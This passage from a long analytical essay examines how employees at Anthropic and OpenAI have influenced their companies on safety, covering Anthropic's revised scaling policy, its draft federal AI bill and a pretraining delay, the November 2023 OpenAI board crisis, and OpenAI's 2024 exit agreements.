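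This is the order that Amodei's theory predicts, but there were other causes. The non-profit now called METR, which tests AI models, helped develop the idea and recommended it to the whole industry. The British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. In May 2024, 16 companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish such frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. That promise explains Meta's and xAI's timing better than competition for researchers does. Dubach notes in *Two Anthropics* that although the OpenAI and DeepMind frameworks share structural features with Anthropic's, the companies may have developed them in parallel.

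Anthropic's influence on its competitors' staff is easier to see. The Google and OpenAI employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" could point to a specific standard that Anthropic had already set in its dispute with the Pentagon.

### The case against founding a rival

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, describes the industry as a prisoner's dilemma that its founders created. OpenAI's founders wanted to stop DeepMind from winning, and Anthropic's wanted to stop OpenAI. All of them say the worst outcome would be a race between companies that distrust each other, yet each new company makes one more likely.

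A safety-minded company may also make the AI race more respectable. The commentator Liron Shapira accepts that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but said in a debate with the YouTuber Rob Miles that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). Miles thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, though he too would have preferred that nobody was building superintelligence.

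It is hard to say how much Anthropic accelerated the race. It had a version of its Claude model in 2022 but held it back, so OpenAI started the chatbot boom. Some critics suspect that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT because it had heard about Claude, but this is a guess. Anthropic later became a strong competitor. According to Big Technology, its annualised revenue rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July.

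Hirschman worried that the people who leave are the ones whose objections were most useful. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024 after complaining that OpenAI put new products ahead of safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who had written at length about the danger of AI seizing power, went there in 2025, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*. But Alberto mentions that Dylan Scandinaro, who works on catastrophic risk, moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. A few well-known moves cannot show how many worried researchers remain at each company.

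Anthropic's competitors might manage without safety-minded researchers, but Anthropic would still have many of them. The founders' plan therefore depends on whether a company with many such employees continues to behave differently once it is large and successful.

### Mission drift and the promise to pause

Mission drift is an organisation's gradual move away from the purpose its staff joined to pursue. Drift at Anthropic would also affect researchers at other companies, because threatening to leave for Anthropic makes little sense if it is no more careful than their current employer.

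There was some tension between safety and competition at Anthropic from early on. When it published its views on safety in March 2023, it said it had chosen not to release Claude in 2022 so that it could use the model for safety research, and that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. But a month later TechCrunch quoted a fundraising document in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

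The first Responsible Scaling Policy settled part of this tension in favour of safety. Anthropic said it would pause training more powerful models if it could not meet its own safety requirements. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly, but not for ordinary competition.

Anthropic dropped this promise in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies instead on public roadmaps for improving safeguards and regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the roadmap's goals can be revised, with public updates when the approach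 changes.

The condition about a lead is a large exception, because no company has a significant lead in a close race. The commitment therefore lapses when a company is most tempted to hurry.

Co-founder Jared Kaplan defended the change to TIME, saying that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models, and that promises made by one company alone no longer made sense if its competitors were racing ahead. If only careful companies stop, the least careful ones lead the field. The argument is reasonable, but it applied almost as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise.

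The ironically titled *Anthropic has solved alignment* gives a harsher interpretation. The old policy was meant to persuade competitors to make similar commitments, but they had not. Anthropic could now defend either racing or dropping its brake as loyalty to the mission, because "a dead company saves nobody". OpenAI had added a similar escape clause in April 2025, saying it might relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's change moved it towards OpenAI's position, the opposite of what a race to the top is supposed to achieve.

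Staff had no vote on the change. Under earlier versions, the board had to approve amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who can appoint directors. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, had resigned about two weeks before the new policy. In his letter, the subject of PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost*, he praised much about Anthropic but wrote that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. He did not mention the policy. In *Why I Left Anthropic*, Sharma wrote that he had only wanted to say goodbye honestly and had not expected so much attention.

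No staff petition against version 3.0 became public. Most employees apparently accepted it, and some probably agreed with Kaplan. Others may have disliked the change but seen no better employer to move to. Anthropic's reputation as the more careful company weakens its employees' threat to leave for a safer rival.

### The draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been quietly showing members of Congress a draft bill to regulate frontier AI. The draft would require companies to test their models, publish the findings, and let independent evaluators examine them. Evaluators would have to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. The companies they evaluated could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

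The dispute was mainly about who could stop a dangerous model. No federal agency except the Commerce Department could ask a federal court in Washington to suspend one. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a suspension required a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

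Wiblin explained why this would be hard to use. The Commerce Secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and prove that nothing less restrictive would work. The judge would not defer to the government's judgement, and any order would expire after 45 days unless the government proved its whole case again. Wiblin thought it unclear whether even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would count as imminent.

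The draft would also have overridden state laws that require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluation. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic had backed one such law, California's SB 53, in 2025 because it thought Washington was too slow. In June 2026 Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. The draft listed halting a dangerous model among the powers states would lose, but a drafting error left that clause without effect.

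Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, said that passing Anthropic's leaked draft bill would leave people less protected against catastrophic risks than existing law does. The New York legislator Alex Bores said it was weaker than Anthropic's own framework from June, and in places weaker than current state law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier companies had offered, but weaker in important ways than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before the House of Representatives. He also criticised the lack of government licensing for evaluators, who he said would compete to offer companies the cheapest and least demanding inspections. The AI writer Mowshowitz collected these reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* and accused Anthropic of putting its business interests above safety.

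A more sympathetic explanation is that Anthropic may not have wanted to give the Trump administration broad powers to shut models down. The administration had banned Anthropic from Pentagon work in February and forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Bullock and Wiblin both found such reluctance understandable. Wiblin proposed leaving more power with the states, or at least letting their attorneys general petition the court too.

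Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text was a discussion draft and did not include everything the company wanted. He pointed out that the damage threshold came from California law and that the draft let a court stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. He promised to rewrite the section on state law to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. Wiblin noted that states still could not halt training or deployment themselves. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, but blamed communication. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thought Cimino had not acknowledged the main problem.

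Staff outside the policy team had little chance to stop the draft if they didn't know about it. Wiblin complained that the private lobbying made it hard for both insiders and outsiders to object, and he urged employees to speak up once it leaked. Mowshowitz published his criticism quickly, partly so that employees could ask questions. The promised rewrite followed pressure from outside critics and only partly addressed their complaint about state law. Employees may also have applied pressure in private, but there is more public evidence that the critics influenced the decision.

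Amodei's next proposals moved further towards the critics' position. On 30 November he called for testing by government agencies or licensed independent organisations, and for a regulator with the power to ban the release of a model that was too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Licensing would answer one of Bullock's objections, if it is written into a bill.

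### Shaya Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, researched training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. He resigned around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, an open letter published on 26 November and updated on 1 December, he said he had left partly because he "no longer felt confident that the world was better off because Anthropic existed" (Zarkesh, 2026).

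Zarkesh believes that Anthropic was founded on a sincere premise and selects altruistic people, and that Amodei cares deeply about the world. He traces the drift to his former colleagues' good intentions. If employees think that Anthropic will do more good than its competitors, keeping it ahead becomes an altruistic goal, and they can justify a compromise on safety by saying that it keeps the company at the frontier. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong a reason Anthropic needed before it would risk falling behind.

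In his account, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it saw pushing the frontier forward as desirable. His account agrees with the published record of 2023 and with the change to the pause commitment in 2026. Anthropic has made a similar argument about countries, saying democracies need a commanding lead over China by 2028 to avoid a neck-and-neck race.

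If Zarkesh is right, hiring safety-minded people is a much weaker check than the founders expected. Employees who fear a catastrophe may support going faster instead of resisting managers who want to, because they are more afraid that another company's model will cause one. Another former employee, quoted in The Week's *Anthropic*, said many staff think it is responsible for the company to gain more power because they believe they are working for all of humanity.

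Zarkesh also thinks that distrust of competitors has become self-serving. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier by saying that others cannot be trusted to lead, which gives it a reason to keep believing the worst of them, particularly Altman and OpenAI. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports that he wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking, and that he now considers his own view of Altman too prejudiced. He thinks it is hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hoped to influence. This advice may be especially hard to follow for a company whose founders left OpenAI over a disagreement about safety. Antitrust law could also be an obstacle, since The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

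Zarkesh is only one former employee, and many of his criticisms became firmer during hundreds of conversations he had after leaving. He says few people leave Anthropic, which makes it hard to know how many of his colleagues agree. IT之家's report of the letter includes no reply from the company.

### The delay of November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November complicates the claim that Anthropic has drifted. In it he proposed regulation and announced that the company would delay pretraining its next generation of models from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. He said the delay would last at least six weeks, that the company wanted better alignment and security before going ahead, and that no safety incident had caused the delay.

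The company accepted this delay eleven days after its shares began trading, when it had new investors to please. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and related work, and that more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller-scale research continued, so the delay will set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. It is still a sacrifice, and the revised scaling policy would not have required one like it from a company without a significant lead.

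Staff may have helped bring about the decision by appealing for a pause after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September. Amodei had committed to a slower pace that month, and he was also under pressure from outside critics. Zarkesh's letter cannot have influenced the decision much, since it came out only four days before the announcement and moving that many engineers takes longer. Amodei kept the decision about when to resume within the company, and said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

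## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

Employees clearly influenced the outcome at OpenAI in 2023, whereas it is hard to tell how much Anthropic's staff contributed to the delay of 2026. OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By Monday night, 747 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and on Wednesday Altman had his job back. Few protests by AI workers, if any, have achieved so much so quickly. But the staff used their leverage against the board, the one body at OpenAI whose duty was to put the company's mission ahead of its profits.

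### A board without shareholders

OpenAI started in 2015 as a non-profit that aimed to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Training models is expensive, so OpenAI later created a commercial subsidiary that could take money from investors and give staff a financial stake. The non-profit's board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, even when investors wanted something else.

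David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described a non-profit board's duties to a jury in 2026, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). A non-profit has no owners, so its directors must be loyal to its purpose. They don't manage the organisation, but they choose and assess the chief executive and may dismiss one who isn't advancing the mission. Schizer was a paid expert for one side in the lawsuit, but this part of his testimony was fairly conventional.

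OpenAI's investors had little formal power. Microsoft had committed $13 billion but had no seat on the board. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) reported that most of the venture capital firms had bought in through a $300 million tender offer in April 2023. The offer entitled them to a share of the profits but gave them no control. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors". However, the directors depended on the company's executives for information about the company.

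By the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's board had six directors. Altman, his co-founder Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at the company. The three outside directors were McCauley, Helen Toner of Georgetown University and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Any four directors could remove the chief executive.

### Five days in November

Sutskever had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. In a sworn deposition in October 2025, part of which was posted online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several departures eventually produced such a majority. At the independent directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in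 it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

On Friday 17 November, the four other directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman resigned from the company, and Murati became interim chief executive. The board's decision surprised the staff and Microsoft.

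Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors spent Saturday and Sunday trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. Nadella also had lawyers prepare the paperwork for a new company to employ people who left OpenAI. Meanwhile, the directors were considering a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever remembered a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. He was very unhappy about the proposed merger, while the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended almost immediately.

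By Sunday Altman was back at OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, and Murati told a director that she planned to rehire him. The board refused to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch who had long argued for more caution about AI. Shortly before midnight in California, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new research group at Microsoft, "together with colleagues".

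The staff's letter spread overnight, and more than 500 people had signed it before 9 a.m. Monday in San Francisco, according to *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023). The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported 747 signatures by the end of the day. The employees demanded that every director resign and that Altman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the Microsoft subsidiary, where Microsoft had assured them there were jobs for everyone.

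Sutskever, who had helped start the crisis, was one of the signatories. On Monday he wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in it. After he changed sides, three directors still held out. A person close to the negotiations said the three were prepared to test whether employees would really quit.

They never tested it. Late on Tuesday the board agreed to a settlement, and Altman returned on Wednesday 22 November. Fortune (2023) commented that day, "Looks like the money won". Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. The new members were Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive who became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back, and the new directors commissioned an investigation.

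### The board's reasons

The directors gave their fullest explanations long afterwards, some of them in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose. In video testimony at the 2026 trial, Toner said there had been "no one single cause" of the dismissal but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (2026)). McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Murati, in recorded testimony, said Altman would tell one person one thing and someone else the opposite (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026)). Altman rejected these descriptions and told the jury that he was honest.

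The law firm WilmerHale investigated Altman's dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the dismissal followed from a breakdown of trust, not from concern about product safety or the pace of development. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. OpenAI did not release the report itself, so outsiders cannot check how the investigators weighed the evidence.

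Sutskever's deposition supports the criticism of how the board acted. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. His memo had recommended that the directors talk to several colleagues, but as far as he knew nobody did. He had not spoken to them himself because it had not occurred to him. He had believed Murati completely, and told the lawyers he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

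The distinction between trust and safety is less clear than the summary makes it sound. One complaint in the memo was about whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go through OpenAI's internal safety review. Sutskever thought Altman had lied about the general counsel's opinion on this, though he later admitted he knew about the matter only secondhand. If the complaint was accurate, it was about both honesty and safety, because directors need truthful reports to know whether the company is doing its safety reviews.

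The trial didn't decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or whether the board had been right about Altman. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for two hours, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk promised to appeal, but the judge thought the jury had plenty of evidence for its finding, Fortune (2026) reported. The testimony is still useful because the witnesses were under oath, although they were recalling events from years earlier and answering questions that lawyers had chosen.

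### Why did almost everyone sign?

The simplest explanation is that the staff were loyal to Altman. Before the letter came out, many of them posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media, and Altman replied to several with hearts. In the letter, they demanded his return and threatened to join a company he would lead.

But the number of signatures is a poor measure of Altman's popularity, because some people signed without trusting him. The signatories included Sutskever, who had written the memo, and Murati, who had supplied most of the evidence for it. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury that she had signed because she was afraid OpenAI's staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety, according to what appears to be a news report reposted on the site SarkariForms.

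The staff also had a lot of money at stake. Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, almost three times the price of the April offer. The new deal was due to close in early December, and Thrive had not yet sent the money. Shontell thought the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. According to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, some investors were also considering writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to put pressure on the board.

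This probably had some effect, but it is hard to say how much. If money was the main motive, employees with many shares to sell should have signed sooner and at a higher rate than recent hires with few or none. No public breakdown of the signatures is available to test this, and because 97% of the staff signed, the two groups can't have differed much by the end. Sutskever, whose stake was worth about $7 billion by May 2026, said he had not been worried about losing his shares. His lawyer did not let him say what they were worth in 2023.

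Testimony best supports the explanation that signers feared the company would collapse. According to Calcalist, Sutskever explained why he changed sides by saying, "had I not done this, the company would be destroyed". Campbell said she had understood Altman's return to be "the best way for OpenAI to not disintegrate". Both had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, since it lets them defend signing without defending Altman. Still, they gave it independently, and it fits what they had previously said or done about safety.

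The fear that OpenAI would collapse was also partly self-fulfilling, because each signature on the letter made collapse more likely if the board refused to give in, and so gave the next employee more reason to sign. An employee who thought 50 colleagues would leave could expect OpenAI to survive, and might have stayed out of the dispute. Once 500 had signed, the same employee had good reason to think the company was finished unless the board gave in. This would explain why support grew from about two-thirds of the staff to nearly all of them in one day, even if many of the later signatories had no strong opinion of Altman.

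Many employees were also angry at the board. They wrote that the directors lacked "competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", and complained that they still did not know why the board had dismissed Altman. In a statement on Sunday, the directors referred only generally to his "lack of transparency", according to The Verge Today. Nadella called their handling of the affair "amateur city" and said he never got a specific explanation (GeekWire).

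One remark by Toner made things worse. OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her reply is defensible as a statement of a non-profit director's duty, since a charity for safe AI might in principle do more good by closing than by continuing. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which it would be true, but he did not think this was such a case. To employees who had received no evidence against Altman, it must have sounded as if the board was willing to sacrifice their work for reasons it wouldn't disclose.

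The same person could easily have had all four of these motives. The fear of collapse and the board's silence probably did most to turn a majority into near-unanimity, because they also affected people who disliked Altman or had few shares. Nearly everyone else had a financial reason not to resist. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way, which suggests the board had hardly considered any of this in advance.

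### Pressure from colleagues and investors

Some of the 747 may have signed reluctantly. Staff pressed Sutskever over the weekend to change sides, according to sources in a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. McCauley said the directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been "an evil coup". Her account is secondhand, so it is weak evidence about the calls.

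On the TED AI Show podcast in May 2024, Toner said that staff had heard only two options, Altman's immediate return or the destruction of the company, and that many were afraid to oppose him because they had seen him retaliate against critics. Toner had lost her board seat in the dispute and had an interest in this explanation, but it could be true even if nobody made threats. Once most of the company had signed the letter, the few who hadn't stood out, and Altman might soon be their boss again. A secret ballot would have counted Altman's supporters more reliably and probably found fewer of them.

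The claim that investors helped write the letter has little support. Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune, wrote that she understood one of the venture capital firms had helped draft it, but she named neither the firm nor a source. If she was right, the letter was partly a tool of investors with a great deal of money at risk. Employees still had to decide whether to sign, and many had begun protesting before the letter appeared.

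The order of events suggests that the board gave way to the staff rather than to investors or Microsoft, although all three wanted much the same thing. Microsoft's conditions for accepting Altman's return to OpenAI were that the board resign and that the company change its governance. Investors and Microsoft lobbied the directors all weekend, but on Sunday night the directors rejected them and appointed Shear. The directors gave way only after nearly the whole company had threatened to leave. Investors still had few legal options, and legal action to force the board out would have taken much longer than two days.

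### Why the threat was credible

The clearest evidence of what changed the directors' minds is the sworn testimony of Toner, who had voted for Altman's dismissal and explained why she could not maintain it. She said that Microsoft's offer had "significantly increased the credibility of employees' threats that they would leave en masse" and given Altman much more leverage to demand his job back. The offer had also changed the directors' view of how best to pursue the mission, according to Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Most of the other cases lack evidence this direct.

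Microsoft's offer made resigning easier. A researcher who resigns alone must find a new job, may lose a visa, and leaves colleagues and unfinished work behind. OpenAI's employees could have kept their colleagues and chief executive and continued similar work at Microsoft, which already had the necessary computers and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Marc Benioff of Salesforce also offered to match the full cash and equity pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to employees on US visas.

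The pending tender offer would normally have kept people from leaving. But employees expected to lose it whether they stayed or left, unless Altman returned. What matters to someone deciding whether to resign is the difference between the two outcomes:

cost of leaving = expected value of staying − expected value of leaving

The board's decision made OpenAI's employees much cheaper to recruit because it put the tender offer in doubt. To illustrate with invented numbers, an employee who plans to sell $2 million of shares in the offer would lose that sale by resigning. In an ordinary month the sale is almost certain, so moving to an employer that matches the salary but offers nothing for the shares costs about $2 million. If the board's decision reduces the chance of the sale to 10%, the expected cost of leaving falls to $200,000, and a $300,000 signing bonus would make the employee better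 off going.

Microsoft seems to have expected to pay far more than that. Nadella testified that bringing over Altman and OpenAI's staff could have cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That would average about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though Altman and other senior people would presumably have received much more than most. The $25 billion figure comes from a single outlet's account of his testimony, but it suggests that employees could have expected Microsoft to make up much of what they lost.

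Nadella said he made the offer because he feared that employees would scatter to other companies, which would have been very bad for both OpenAI and Microsoft. He was protecting an investment, which he had reason to do whether or not the staff were right about Altman.

The threat was probably weaker than it looked. The signatories said only that they "may choose to resign", and 747 people could hardly have started at Microsoft the following week. Campbell signed to avoid working there, and others may have done the same. But the directors didn't need to believe that everyone would leave. If only half of the signatories had left, OpenAI would have lost nearly half of its staff, and with them most of its ability to influence how anyone developed AI.

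### What the letter reveals about views on safety

The evidence doesn't support the view that 97% of OpenAI's staff chose speed over caution. The board had not told employees that it was acting for the sake of safety, and they hadn't seen the memo, so they could not have rejected a safety argument from the board. The view follows from early press reports, which described the crisis as a fight between people who wanted to move quickly and people who wanted to be careful.

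Campbell's testimony shows that someone could sign out of concern for safety. She left OpenAI after it dissolved her team in 2024. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 she was one of 12 former employees, most of whom had held safety or policy jobs, to ask to submit a brief in Musk's case. Another of the 12, Todor Markov, said that much of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he would lose a lot of money if Musk won. The 12 are a small, self-selected group, but they show that some people who had worked at OpenAI cared enough about its mission to act against their own financial interest.

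The letter does support the narrower conclusion that most employees were not willing to let OpenAI break up to preserve the board's independence, at least not for a reason the board would not explain. Neither the appointment of Shear, who was known for his worries about AI, nor his promise of an independent investigation persuaded them to wait. A safety-minded employee could reasonably have concluded that the board had become more dangerous to the mission than Altman. But anyone relying on the board to stop a reckless launch would have learned that it could not dismiss the chief executive against the wishes of the staff, Microsoft and the investors.

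The change in the board lasted. Nadella acknowledged at the trial that he had vetoed some board candidates and approved others. He had suggested mainly business leaders because, he said, "I didn't think the challenge was safety". Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors had formally appointed their successors, and Nadella said the board could have ignored his suggestions. Campbell was concerned that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they replaced. In 2025 OpenAI restructured, leaving the non-profit with 26% of the commercial company. Taylor testified that the non-profit's board still controlled both organisations, but almost all of its members also sat on the company's board.

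### Could staff make the same threat for safety?

If OpenAI's employees had instead threatened in 2023 to leave unless Altman delayed a model for more safety testing, they would have been just as hard to replace and could have circulated a letter just as quickly. But Microsoft would have had little reason to help them, because a delay would have hurt its business. Investors would have supported management, and the tender offer would have become a reason for employees to stay, since their protest could have put it at risk.

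Employees would probably also have been less united in a dispute over safety testing. Everyone at OpenAI could see that Altman had gone, and management could meet the demand for his return in a day. Employees who agreed that a model needed more testing might still have disagreed over whether to ask for another month or another year.

The most plausible employer for such a group would be a competitor with a reputation for safety. Anthropic was too small to take on 770 people in 2023, but it would be much better able to now. It would gain from hiring them, just as Microsoft would have. But if they went back to building frontier models there, the race would continue at about the same speed. The threat to leave would therefore be more useful for making one company keep a specific promise about testing than for slowing the whole industry.

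A smaller version may be more realistic, in which a competitor or philanthropist promises in advance to match the pay and shares of any researcher who resigns because a company has broken a published safety commitment. At the average implied by Nadella's estimate, doing this for 40 people would cost about $1.3 billion, which a large company could afford. An independent body would have to decide whether the commitment had been broken, because otherwise a rival could use the offer to poach staff. Researchers would then no longer have to choose between objecting and keeping their shares. The company would have to take the threat of resignations seriously even if only one important team was likely to accept the offer.

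## OpenAI's exit agreements and the right-to-warn letter, 2024

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI withdrew these terms within a week of the first press report about them. In June, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked the leading AI companies for a much broader right to warn the public about danger. The companies and the legislators who took up the idea have granted only part of that right.

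### The Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over four years. Experiments on large models need a lot of computing power, and with a guaranteed share the team would not have had to compete with product teams for chips.

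The promise was less generous than it sounded, because OpenAI was acquiring chips quickly. If its computing power grew tenfold in those four years, 20% of the 2023 amount would be only 2% of the new total. Even so, the team apparently did not get it. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that its share never came close to 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. Saunders (2024), who had spent three years at OpenAI, told the US Senate in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that the team's leaders and many key researchers "resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed". These accounts come from former employees or anonymous sources, but they agree with one another.

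Sutskever announced his resignation on 14 May 2024, a day after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a new model for ChatGPT. Leike resigned the same week and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Another former employee later called the company's safety work "rushed and not very solid". The Office of Senator Warren (2024) quoted both complaints in a letter to Altman that August and observed that OpenAI's staff seemed to air their safety concerns publicly only after a product was out, which was too late to delay the launch.

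The resignations had little visible effect on OpenAI's research priorities. Later in May the board formed a safety and security committee, with Altman as a member. On 1 August Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company. This was looser than the original promise, because "safety efforts" could include filtering ChatGPT's answers or testing a product before launch, which the company would have to do anyway, whereas the Superalignment team was studying how to control systems that did not exist yet. Hirschman's worry about exit seems justified here, since OpenAI lost many of the people best placed to point out this difference and changed little in response.

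The departures had a larger effect indirectly. People were leaving OpenAI in apparent disagreement but saying very little about it, and Vox found out why.

### What departing staff had to sign

Employees who resigned from OpenAI received a separation agreement with nondisclosure and non-disparagement terms. According to a Vox report quoted in Willison (2024), the agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that the agreement existed was a breach. Anyone who refused to sign or later broke the terms could lose all their vested equity. Gizmodo reported that some people had only a week to decide.

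OpenAI's legal basis for taking back vested equity was in the incorporation documents of the holding company that handled staff equity. Vox reporter Kelsey Piper described these documents as giving the company almost arbitrary power to reclaim it. Business Insider reported that Altman signed them on 10 April 2023. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

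Altman said OpenAI had never actually cancelled anyone's vested equity. But the threat could work without being carried out, because what mattered to a departing employee was the expected loss:

expected cost of refusing = chance of cancellation × value of vested equity

For example, someone with $2 million in vested equity who saw a 10% chance of losing it would face an expected loss of $200,000 by refusing to sign. In return they would gain the freedom to criticise OpenAI, which mostly benefits other people. The secrecy clause made the chance of cancellation hard to estimate, because earlier leavers who had signed could not say what had happened to them. It also made it harder for departing staff to refuse together.

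Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says this put nearly $2 million of his at risk. He told Vox that he had gradually lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to responsibly handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

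Vox published its report on 17 May. The next day Altman wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that OpenAI would not take it from people who refused to sign. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes a post in which he also said that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. On 22 May Vox published leaked documents signed by Altman and other senior executives. The signatures made it harder to believe that no one had noticed the terms, though executives sometimes sign documents without reading them closely.

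OpenAI gave way the following day, six days after the first report. It told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released most of them from the non-disparagement terms. It kept those terms only in agreements where it had also promised not to criticise the employee. In July it sent a further notice and updated its documents, as it explained to a group of senators.

### Why OpenAI gave way

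Pressure from former staff and the press almost certainly caused this change. OpenAI withdrew the specific terms Vox had described, and did so before the senators and the securities regulator became involved that summer. The effects of former staff and the press are impossible to separate, because Kokotajlo's refusal had not led OpenAI to change its terms before Vox reported them, and Vox could not have reported the story without former employees and leaked documents.

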